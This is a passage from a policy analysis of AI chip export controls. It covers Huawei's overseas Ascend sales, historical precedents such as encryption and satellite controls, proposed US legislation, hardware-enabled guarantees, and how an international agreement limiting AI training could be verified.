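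Huawei is competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government. The Trump administration responded by working on a rival bid, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) names Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei is exploring. Bloomberg says the company wants a foothold across the Middle East, but names only Egypt as a customer there.

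South Korea is a more surprising target because it is one of the allied countries that supply chips. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reports that Huawei planned to launch its AI chips there in the fourth quarter of 2026 and attributes the opportunity to growing demand for AI infrastructure.

Huawei's cloud division also began renting Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers on November 30, the same day Nvidia announced its tracking requirement. The timing was a coincidence, because Huawei had published its timetable in September (TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026)). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes, but it hasn't published how many chips or customers the service has.

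| Market | What Huawei offered | Number of chips | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 910C chips for a national project | unknown, at most about 30,000 | government leaning towards Huawei in September, nothing signed |
| Egypt | a government data centre | unknown | US preparing a rival bid in August |
| South Korea | first launch of Ascend chips | unknown | planned for late 2026 |
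| Latin America | possible deployment | unknown | under consideration in June, before Huawei paused its global plans |
| Overseas cloud customers | rented Ascend 950 clusters | unknown | on sale since November 30 |

### What has decided the outcomes

The supply of Chinese chips has mattered most so far. Huawei's chip shortage in China stalled the Latin American plans that Patrick reported, and the 910C had sold out in China just before the reports that Malaysia wanted it. Filling the largest possible Malaysian order would take about 7% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and Chinese customers would have to wait longer.

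Huawei or Beijing might accept that cost to win a prestigious foreign customer. A first sale to a government would be good advertising, so it wouldn't necessarily mean Huawei had chips to spare.

The United States has also pressed foreign buyers to avoid Huawei's Ascend chips. Its May 2025 guidance against using them singled out the 910C and applied anywhere in the world, as Stan notes, so Washington was claiming authority over deals between Huawei and foreign buyers. The claim has some factual basis for the 910C, because teardowns in 2025 found processors made by TSMC inside it. But no government has yet tested the guidance by publicly refusing to follow it.

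How much the warning deters a buyer depends on what else the buyer needs from American companies. A national telephone company probably needs a lot. Since November 19 it has also needed an American licence to import any advanced Nvidia chips, which gives Washington a second way to punish a purchase from Huawei. But the same requirement gives Malaysia a reason to want a supplier Washington doesn't control. In Egypt, American officials apply gentler pressure by trying to make a better offer.

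Huawei's software has probably discouraged some customers too, since a foreign company would have to move its programs to CANN with fewer experienced engineers nearby. But nobody has publicly given the software as the reason for turning down Ascend chips.

A preference for untracked chips is the hardest influence to detect. The reports on Malaysia mention control over national data, and one person familiar with the government's discussions said it regarded the decision as purely commercial. A government that wants control over its data may also not want software that reports to American auditors. The Chip Security Act had been public for 16 months by then, so Malaysian officials could have been anticipating its tracking rules, but nobody involved is reported to have mentioned them.

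### What would show a shift

It is too early to judge how any buyer has responded to the November rules. Large companies take months to choose hardware, and Huawei couldn't have delivered a big order so soon. The effects of tracking will also be hard to separate from those of licensing, because the two measures arrived within two weeks of each other, but it should help that they don't apply to the same buyers.

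| Buyer | New licence requirement | Reported halt to Nvidia servers | Fleet Intelligence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local neocloud in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand | yes | yes | yes |
| Local neocloud in Brazil | yes | no | yes |
| Non-US neocloud where licensing hasn't changed | no | no | yes |
| Qualifying US-headquartered company in Malaysia | no, but the exporter must report | possibly | no |

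If buyers in the first two rows turn to Huawei and those in the third don't, denial is the likely cause. If the third group also turned to Huawei, that would be much better evidence against tracking. Some buyers in that group might switch to AMD instead, because Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover AMD's chips. Nvidia would then lose sales, but coverage would stay the same because AMD is a bound supplier. The Chip Security Act would largely remove the option of switching to AMD to avoid tracking, because it would apply to advanced chips from any seller.

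The most useful figure would be the number of Ascend chips in use by customers outside China. Replacing 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 290,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly ten times the largest possible Malaysian order. Exports of a few thousand chips would therefore be weak evidence about buyers in general. Exports above 100,000 a year, while Chinese customers were still waiting for chips, would be a real change.

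Customs records won't show all foreign use of Chinese chips, because a company abroad can rent Ascend chips that never leave China. Those rentals would become visible only if Huawei published the overseas revenue or capacity of its new cloud service, or if a large foreign customer disclosed a contract.

Nvidia could report how many chips its Fleet Intelligence software covers, how many neoclouds refused it, and what those companies bought instead. BIS could publish how long licences take for customers who run the software and for those who don't. If coverage grew from 100,000 chips to a million or more over the next year while Nvidia's sales to foreign neoclouds held up, it would be hard to argue that location checks drive customers away. A fall in sales would be weaker evidence that they do, unless sales also fell in countries where buyers could still get Nvidia chips without a new licence.

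## What happened when earlier technology controls met foreign suppliers?

For decades, American officials have had to decide what to do when buyers can get a controlled product from a foreign supplier. The two best-documented cases are encryption in the 1990s and commercial satellites after 1999. In both, the US government eventually relaxed its rules, although foreign competition was only one of the reasons.

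### The legal test

US export law calls this problem foreign availability, and companies can petition the government to assess it. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a controlled item must meet four conditions:

- The country in question can actually get it, by making it or by buying it from a third country.
- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- Its quality is comparable to that of the American item.
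- There is enough of it to make the control ineffective.

BIS assesses the item and makes a recommendation, and the Secretary of Commerce decides, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

The procedure has rarely changed a control. Congress amended the law in 1985 to shorten the list of controlled products, but its audit agency, GAO (1987), found that the list was no shorter. GAO's *Export Controls* reported a year later that nine completed assessments had taken 16 months on average, rather than the 90 days Congress had intended. They were slow partly because the Commerce Department didn't like to decide without the Defense Department's agreement.

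In 2014 BIS began its first foreign availability assessment in more than 20 years, after a petition from SEMI, a trade association for chip-equipment makers. The petition concerned plasma etching machines, which carve fine patterns into silicon. The United States restricted exports of machines that could make features of 65 nanometres or less. According to Semiconductor Digest, SEMI had identified a Chinese manufacturer of comparable machines. The manufacturer was AMEC, which was then ten years old.

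The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed with SEMI within seven months. Its *Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) announced a proposal to drop the control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates such rules. Later that year, BIS made the machines eligible for an exception that lets exporters supply civilian customers without applying for a licence.

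A company couldn't easily use the same procedure against the AI chip rules. It applies to items that the government controls for national security reasons, but BIS formally bases its main AI chip controls on regional stability.

Officials sometimes consider foreign availability without a petition. In 2006 BIS drafted a rule restricting 77 categories of goods with possible military uses in China, then dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. According to *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), availability from other countries ranked last of the officials' three criteria, after military relevance and the size of American exports. It may therefore have been the deciding factor for only a few of the 18.

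### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. Until 1996 the US government treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

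The Clinton administration hoped to allow stronger encryption while keeping the government's ability to read encrypted messages. Its Clipper Chip of 1993 used an 80-bit key, and two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a chip's messages. Companies could choose whether to use the chip. AT&T built it into a device for securing telephone calls, but few customers outside government bought one. Nvidia's David Reber cites the Clipper Chip as a warning against kill switches.

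Clipper's government-access feature was also easy to defeat. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge the data that let the government identify the right key. The chip verified this data with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a computer could try values until one passed. The user would then have strong encryption that the government couldn't read.

In late 1996 the administration tried tying exports to a similar feature. A company could export 56-bit products if it submitted a plan to develop versions with key recovery, a way for an authorised third party to obtain the key. After a one-time review, it could export products that already had key recovery, with keys of any length. This policy is the closest precedent for a feature mandate on AI chips, because companies had to add a function that many customers disliked to be able to sell their best products abroad.

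Foreign developers didn't have to add key recovery. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and the researchers judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

Three months after the survey came out, the government announced it would drop most of the limits. The new rules took effect in January 2000. They still required a product review before sale and let the government stop sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

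CSPRI describes its *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. The hedge is justified, because the government had been loosening the limits since 1996 and faced other pressure to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes bills in Congress to relax the rules and court cases in which opponents argued that the rules violated freedom of speech.

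It is also unclear how much of the foreign industry existed because of the controls. Researchers had published the main encryption methods, so a programmer anywhere could turn them into a product. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Washington had lifted most of the limits 16 years earlier, so foreign developers evidently didn't need American restrictions to stay in business. The two surveys gathered their lists differently, so the drop from 805 to 546 doesn't mean the foreign industry had shrunk.

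Neither survey measured how many people used the foreign products. In the late 1990s most people abroad still used American browsers from Netscape and Microsoft, often in export versions with 40-bit encryption, even though stronger foreign encryption existed.

### Satellites

In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports. It acted after allegations that two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had given China useful missile technology while investigating failed rocket launches. American companies then needed the same kind of licence to export communications satellites, or parts for them, as to export weapons. Buyers also couldn't launch satellites with American parts on Chinese rockets.

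Europe's satellite manufacturers were already experienced. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space began offering "ITAR-free" satellites, which it said contained no parts covered by the American rules. Chinese operators bought several, including Chinasat 6B, which a Chinese rocket launched in 2007.

Thales Alenia Space's ITAR-free satellites turned out to depend on American parts. In 2013 the US State Department fined the American company Aeroflex $8 million for exporting electronic components without the required licences, including some used in these satellites. Thales Alenia Space then stopped selling the line. Huawei's Ascend chips have had a similar weakness.

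Estimates of what the rules cost American companies vary widely. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) drew on a survey of the US space industry, in which companies blamed the rules for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, according to CSIS. That was about 1% of the industry's total revenue but 17% of its foreign sales. The Aerospace Industries Association put lost satellite revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*.

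The association's figure is about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the survey's $0.6 billion. The association's members and many of the surveyed companies wanted looser rules. A company also can't know for certain why a customer chose a rival. European manufacturers were already good competitors, so some of the sales would have gone to Europe under any rules. Worldwide demand for satellites also fell after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s.

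Later figures suggest that the ITAR rules slowed exports without stopping their growth. According to slides by Christopher Nelson, a Commerce Department analyst, the US space industry's foreign sales grew 48%, from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012, while domestic sales grew 17%. The rules applied throughout that period. Companies did not rank export controls among the ten main threats to their long-term survival, although larger companies mentioned them more often.

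Smaller companies may have suffered more. SpaceNews described a report, based on a government survey of more than 200 companies, that found component suppliers were hit especially hard because they relied on exports to help pay for research. Nelson's figures wouldn't include companies that had gone out of business by 2012.

In May 2014 the US government moved most commercial, scientific and civil satellites and their parts back under Commerce Department rules (SatNews, *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed*, 2014), but it kept the ban on exporting them to China. Three years later the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the reform fell short and had taken too long (AIA, 2017).

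### Why a small rival can matter

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines how much power a dominant supplier loses when buyers have an alternative. In its model, a country threatens to cut off foreign buyers unless they do something against their interests, such as making a political concession. The country's power is measured by how much a buyer would lose if it were cut off. A buyer will refuse any demand that would leave it worse off than that.

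Suppose the dominant country controls a share *ω* of a buyer's foreign supply. If it cuts the buyer off, the effective price of that supply rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1 / (*σ* − 1)),

where *σ* measures how easily the buyer can substitute one foreign supplier's product for another's. It has to be greater than 1, and a low value means that substitution is hard.

The table uses *σ* = 2, which makes the exponent 1. The last column covers the simplest version of the model, where the buyer splits its spending between domestic and foreign supplies in fixed proportions. Power is then proportional to the logarithm of the price increase, so the percentages are the same for any *σ*.

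| Share the dominant country controls | Price increase if it cuts supply | Power, compared with 99% control |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 20-fold | 65% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 50% |
| 85% | 6.7-fold | 41% |
| 80% | 5-fold | 35% |

When the rival's share grows from 1% to 10%, the dominant country loses half its power, while growth from 10% to 20% reduces that power much less. This means that the burden buyers would accept from a mandated feature falls quickly once they have even a small alternative.

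By the same formula, cutting Nvidia's share from 99% to 96% would reduce the US government's power by 30%. Nvidia's share of its combined output with Huawei this year is roughly 96%. But *ω* refers to what a particular country buys, so worldwide production can be misleading. Malaysia buys almost none of Huawei's Ascend chips, so its *ω* is still close to 100% even if Huawei supplies much of China.

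The model also assumes that buyers can buy more from the rival without raising its price. That is reasonable for a small country buying from a company with spare capacity, but Huawei has already sold everything it can make. Its small market share therefore gives other buyers less protection than the table implies.

Clayton and colleagues argue that governments will also prepare before anyone threatens them. A government may subsidise a domestic alternative or restrict imports from the dominant country, even though the alternative is worse. In their basic model of payment systems, every country cuts itself off completely and all end up worse off. The dominant country does better if it can credibly promise to limit its demands, because others then have less reason to leave.

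*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an IMF article by the same economists, uses Russia as an example. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia expanded its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. The economists think this helps explain why the much larger financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Russia also had other protections, including its oil and gas income, so the example fits the theory but is not a clean test of it.

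They have also estimated power for finance and for broad groups of goods, but not for AI chips. Finance might differ from AI chips because a payment system becomes more useful as more people join it. Additional users make an AI chip more useful mainly through shared software, such as CUDA.

### How Chinese companies replaced their suppliers

Studies of recent controls show that Chinese companies found replacements, but often imperfect ones. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) tracked Chinese companies after the US government put them on its restriction lists. The companies dropped American suppliers and added Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing non-American suppliers also earned more, particularly those in countries allied with the United States.

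The American suppliers didn't replace the customers they lost, at least within three years. Their shares fell by about 2.5% on average after the announcements, a combined loss of $130 billion.

A new supplier may provide fewer products or worse ones. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that being put on the Entity List reduced a Chinese company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%. The companies usually survived, however, whereas some commentators had expected the sanctions on Huawei to be a "lethal blow", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). Both studies cover many industries, so the results for chip companies alone could differ.

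*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) examined four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. Those from the European Union rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%.

Most of those machines came from allied countries that could have refused to sell them, so the extra sales reflected poor coordination among governments whose companies are bound suppliers. Chinese factories may also have contributed to the increase by buying early because they expected tighter rules, as the theory predicts. Taiwan was the exception, as its exports of both chips and equipment to China fell.

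The 2007 rule on goods with military uses had a different effect. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported the goods BIS left off the list. Imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and imports from the whole world fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers hadn't filled the gap. Since officials had considered foreign availability when they drew up the final list, the goods that stayed on it may have been unusually hard to replace.

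The affected companies increased their R&D spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods. The patents suggest that Chinese companies were trying to make replacements, but they don't show that anyone could make good ones in quantity.

Two other studies reach similar conclusions. *Geoeconomic Pressure* uses AI to analyse what companies say about government restrictions and finds that companies affected by export controls are especially likely to invest in research. The IMF article reports that Chinese companies invested in research after the chip controls.

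China was also spending heavily to become more self-reliant, so controls can't explain everything that happened. Liu and colleagues account for this better than most studies, since the two groups of companies they compare operated under the same Chinese policies. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* offers electric cars as a comparison. Chinese carmakers became strong competitors without an American ban on selling them the technology. Tesla helped develop Chinese suppliers that now sell to its competitors, and many of its early Chinese employees have moved to rival firms.

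### How far the comparison goes

AI chips partly resemble each of the earlier cases, but they are much harder to supply than encryption and currently face weaker foreign competition than satellites did.

| | Encryption | Satellites | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main foreign rivals | hundreds of developers | established European manufacturers | Huawei and smaller Chinese designers |
| What supplying one more customer takes | copying a file | building a satellite | more wafers and memory |
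| Rivals' dependence on allied suppliers | little | American components | tools, parts and often memory |
| What the US government did | dropped most limits in 2000 | eased the rules in 2014 | agreed to H20 and H200 sales in 2025, but added new controls in 2026 |

One good foreign software product was nearly enough to meet both the quality and quantity conditions in the legal test, because developers could copy it for almost nothing. Huawei's 910C might meet the quality condition when compared with the H20, at least for work limited by arithmetic speed, but not when compared with the B300. Huawei would also fail the quantity condition in most markets, since it can't fill its orders at home.

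Clipper's failure is weaker evidence against location verification than it seems. Customers who didn't want Clipper could use free programs such as PGP, written by the American Phil Zimmermann, and lose nothing. Clipper also gave the government a way to read private messages, while a location check only gives a chip's approximate position. A remote shutdown feature would be more like Clipper, because customers would again have to trust a foreign government not to misuse its access.

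Satellite export controls are a better guide to what could happen if Huawei catches up. European manufacturers already made satellites of similar quality, so a licensing delay was sometimes enough for an American company to lose a sale. Huawei still needs much better factories and memory, which will probably take years to get.

The etching case shows that foreign companies can sometimes copy chipmaking tools. AMEC took about ten years to produce etching machines good enough for BIS to relax a control. But etching was one step in making chips, and several companies already knew how to build the machines. Only ASML has ever sold an EUV machine, which took about two decades of development and specialised parts from several countries.

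## What can governments do about chips they cannot bind?

Allied governments can try to slow Huawei's production, compete for its customers, design features that buyers will accept, or negotiate with Beijing. If those fail, they can settle for covering most chips and monitor the rest from outside. Some of these options conflict. For example, a government that has spent years cutting SMIC off from chipmaking tools will find it harder to get inspectors into SMIC's factories.

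### Slowing Chinese production

The boldest plan for slowing Huawei and SMIC is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in April 2026. It targets a gap between allies that lets ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron service chipmaking machines in China's advanced factories while American companies can't, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

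The original text, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has two kinds of control:

- **On tools.** Nobody could sell certain equipment anywhere in China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. The list includes all immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC needs for its best chips, and the tools that make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).
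- **On factories.** Chinese factories that make advanced chips would lose access to all goods under American export law, and to servicing. So would every site belonging to Huawei, SMIC, CXMT or a Chinese toolmaker. Servicing includes remote help, software updates and training.

Under the Act, American officials would have 150 days to persuade other toolmaking countries to adopt the same rules, and could extend the deadline once, by 90 days. Chinese factories might therefore have up to eight months to stock up on machines. If a country refused, officials would have to apply American law directly to its companies. They could claim authority over any foreign machine with even a trace of controlled American content. The Act would expire after five years.

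Congressional leaders have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who considers the act too broad, says it may be delayed until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

The servicing ban could have a faster effect than the sales ban, because SMIC already owns the machines it is using. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at Chinese factories to calibrate tools and replace worn parts. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year without these engineers. ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful, because most of the engineers are Chinese and hired locally, and SMIC could offer them jobs.

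Parts would be harder to replace than people. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, which usually comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. Nobody seems to know how long SMIC could keep its machines running with substitutes and copies.

Opponents of such bans argue that the bans make China build its own tools sooner. That seems right for etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges Chinese machines to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers customers they could mostly serve, though with slower machines and too few of them at first. The argument seems weaker for lithography, since Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced Chinese machines until after 2030, and ChinaTalk thinks losing ASML's machines could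 stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

Chinese companies were also replacing foreign tools before most of the controls existed, as YMTC did from 2019, so continued sales would make the effort less urgent but wouldn't stop it. The case for denial is therefore much stronger for lithography machines, their parts and their servicing than for the Act's full list. If Congress passed the Act in early 2027, it would lapse in early 2032, perhaps just as Chinese lithography machines were starting to arrive.

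The other cost falls on allies. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch government has promised to do all it can to stop the MATCH Act. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

ChinaTalk cites the events of 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, because the United States has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the tool ban threatens companies' profits rather than a country's energy supply. That may be too optimistic. If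 the Netherlands did resist, Washington would have to decide whether to punish ASML, the company on which the allied position in lithography depends.

The MATCH Act would do little about smuggled memory, since the smugglers don't name Huawei as their customer. Even if Huawei had no foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled, coverage in 2026 would rise only from 96.3% to 97.9%, counting just Nvidia and Huawei.

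### Selling chips to keep buyers dependent

Some American officials would rather let China keep buying American chips. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), David Sacks argued as the White House's AI czar that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own chips. On this view, strict controls gave Huawei and Cambricon customers they couldn't have won otherwise, and cost American companies revenue they could have spent on research. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a similar case.

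Keeping Chinese companies on Nvidia chips could serve governance as well as commercial aims, because a future mandate for chip features might cover any company that stays.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales capped shipments to China at half of each chip's American sales, which Khawam says would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. That is about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. Exporters had to certify that their customers would keep the chips away from the Chinese military. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could check this, because a buyer can move the chips once they are inside China.

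Events since then have weakened the theory. Beijing held most of the H200s in Hong Kong, and it reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips along with their imports. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, told state media that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". A government with that aim will keep subsidising Huawei while using American chips for as long as they help.

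Chip sales to China also do little to weaken Huawei at the moment, because Huawei already sells every AI chip it makes. If Alibaba buys an H200, Huawei sells its chip to someone else, and China ends up with both chips. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang had raised Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's transcript.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is Congress's main attempt to limit these sales. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would treat chips in two ways:

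- **H200-class chips.** The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence for China, and Congress could vote to block the sale. The bill would also cancel existing licences.
- **Blackwell-class chips.** The department would have to refuse every application. The same would apply to weaker chips that met the H200-class performance threshold and first went on sale after January 1, 2026, so that Nvidia couldn't design another product to fit just under the limit.

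The mandatory refusal would stop more chip sales than Congress's power to block them. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s, and members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block such sales. None has succeeded, because the president can veto them.

The length of the Blackwell ban has changed between versions. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the House text would bar sales for at least two years. The text congressional leaders want in the defence bill would bar them for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. The Senate version would also require certifications about each sale, and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says one aim is to keep American customers from waiting behind Chinese ones.

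An 18-month ban would encourage Chinese companies to move more programs to CANN, Huawei's software, and that would be hard to undo. But the Trump administration already bans Blackwell sales to China, so the Act would mainly stop the president from trading that ban away. A ban starting in early 2027 could end in mid-2028, before Huawei's Eric Xu expects the chip shortage to end. While the shortage lasts, Huawei can charge higher prices in Nvidia's absence but can't sell many more chips. The argument for selling to China will get stronger if Huawei ever has chips to spare.

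It is already stronger for third countries, where Huawei has made few sales and the buyers aren't under orders from Beijing. The House version of the Act would let qualifying American cloud companies put chips in most countries without some of the usual licences, as long as the companies kept ownership and control of the chips. Local customers could rent the computing power they needed, and the chips would stay with companies that American officials can regulate.

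### Features that a buyer could check

Keeping those customers is easier if they can check the chips for themselves. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose as a device that rival governments could both trust. It has three main parts:

- **The guarantee processor**, already suggested for metering usage, is sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. It signs and encrypts the data that leaves.
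- **A tamper response** wipes the device's secret keys if someone tries to open the enclosure. It can also burn out tiny fuses that disable the chip. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.
- **Updatable rules** are optional. The owner might set them, or a group of governments might have to approve each change.

An inspector can use the device to check a narrow claim without learning anything else. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 of these chips. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations, and together the processors sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit. The inspector never learns the exact total or sees the model.

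The main risk for buyers comes from rules that can stop the chip from working. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that the device could block the chip if its owner didn't install a firmware update every few months. This would bring back much of the risk of a kill switch.

One proposal is to require several major governments to sign each rule change, so that Washington couldn't turn the chips against one country by itself. This protects a buyer from a hostile update, but it might not help if the signing governments disagreed and no update arrived before the deadline. A buyer could avoid that problem by insisting on a device without enforcement or on a very long interval between updates.

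#### Could anything still be hidden?

Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the full design and source code of the guarantee system. Experts from rival countries would review it together and ask the reason for every odd choice. They would then take finished parts at random, cut them open and compare them with the published design. Inspectors would also watch the factories that made the parts.

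Random sampling works well if the manufacturer has altered many chips. Suppose a buyer orders 10,000 chips, 100 of which have a hidden change. A sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. If only ten were altered, the sample would miss them all about 74% of the time. Destroying the 300 sampled chips would cost $12 million at $40,000 each, or 3% of the order.

This calculation assumes that the inspectors would recognise the change if they saw it. The AI chip is too complex to check completely, and its full design is a trade secret. The guarantee processor is much easier to examine, and it could make secret reports from the AI chip difficult to send because all traffic passes through it. But it couldn't rule out a hidden circuit that made the AI chip fail on a certain date or after a particular pattern in its ordinary input, since neither trigger requires a suspicious message.

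So buyers could become fairly confident that the chip wasn't reporting on them, but less confident that nobody could disable it. They could still check far more than they can today. That might satisfy a Malaysian cloud company, but a Chinese ministry that expects a conflict with the United States would probably want a Chinese chip anyway.

Nobody can buy such a device yet. Petrie and colleagues think that making one secure against a determined government could take several years. Scher and Thiergart think companies could design and test a simpler version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Early versions might reprogram the network card that already connects each server and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. A government that wanted buyers to accept the finished device could start by using it in its own data centres.

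### An agreement that covers Chinese factories

Controls on allied chip makers do not add any device to Huawei's Ascend chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any country able to make AI chips could leave a flexHEG agreement by making chips without the device. Only the Chinese government can make Huawei and SMIC take part, and it would presumably want allied chip makers to accept the same terms.

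Under the full agreement Barnett describes, governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Companies could keep running existing models that weren't dangerous.

Inspectors in China would first have to count the chips. They would need access to SMIC's advanced lines, the factories linked to Huawei, and the packaging plants that join processors to memory. Counting wafers would not give them the number of working chips, because many dies fail and only the manufacturer knows exactly how many.

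Huawei is expected to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year, which need 2.14 million working dies. If the factories told inspectors that 35% of their dies worked when 40% did, they could divert about 300,000 good dies, enough for 150,000 chips or 77,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to test or destroy the rejected dies to rule this out.

Counting memory provides a second check on the number of processors. Each 950DT needs HBM, which only CXMT and XMC make in China, so a mismatch between the memory and processor counts would reveal cheating. The check is weaker for the 950PR, which probably uses the same kind of memory as phones and laptops.

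Inspectors would also have to find older chips and either seal them in place or watch them with cameras. Huawei made roughly 900,000 Ascends in late 2024 and 2025, and these are now spread among many owners. Both methods work with chips as they are, so monitoring could begin without Huawei redesigning anything.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre logs the jobs that each chip runs. Inspectors repeat some of those jobs in a facility that both sides trust and see whether the results match. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a forbidden training run. Building a facility that both sides trust may be the hardest part, because the jobs could reveal valuable models. Interviews and whistleblower rewards would help catch activity missing from the logs.

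#### Why either government might refuse

Inspectors at SMIC would learn its yields, what tools it has and perhaps how it got them. American officials would want this information to write better export controls, so Beijing could reasonably refuse to let inspectors in while the United States was still trying to close the factories down. Beijing could also see a monitoring system as a way to lock in the allied lead, since Nvidia alone makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei.

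The United States would have more to open to inspection. Chinese inspectors would want to see American data centres and TSMC's shipments, and they would ask about chips at military sites, which Barnett expects any country to find difficult. The leader would also lose more from a common limit on training. If nobody could exceed 10^26 operations, many of Nvidia's extra chips would lose their value for training, though companies could still use them to run models.

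Rivals can accept inspections even when they deeply distrust each other. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union each allowed intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties. But AI chips, unlike missiles, fit in a suitcase and mostly belong to companies. Barnett doesn't expect today's leaders to accept this kind of monitoring unless they come to see it as the only way to avoid a disaster.

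Petrie and colleagues tried to work out when an agreement would hold. In their model, neither side cheats if three things are true: cheaters have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows, a race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A simplified calculation shows where the numbers come from. Give the agreement a value of 1, and losing or catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating is then worth

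0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

almost the same as staying in. If leaders thought a catastrophe was only 5% likely, cheating would be worth about 1.07 and would look attractive. At 20% it would be worth 0.9. The values are guesses, but they suggest that whether an agreement lasts depends heavily on how dangerous both governments think AI is. Better inspections would also help, by catching cheating early and so reducing its chance of success.

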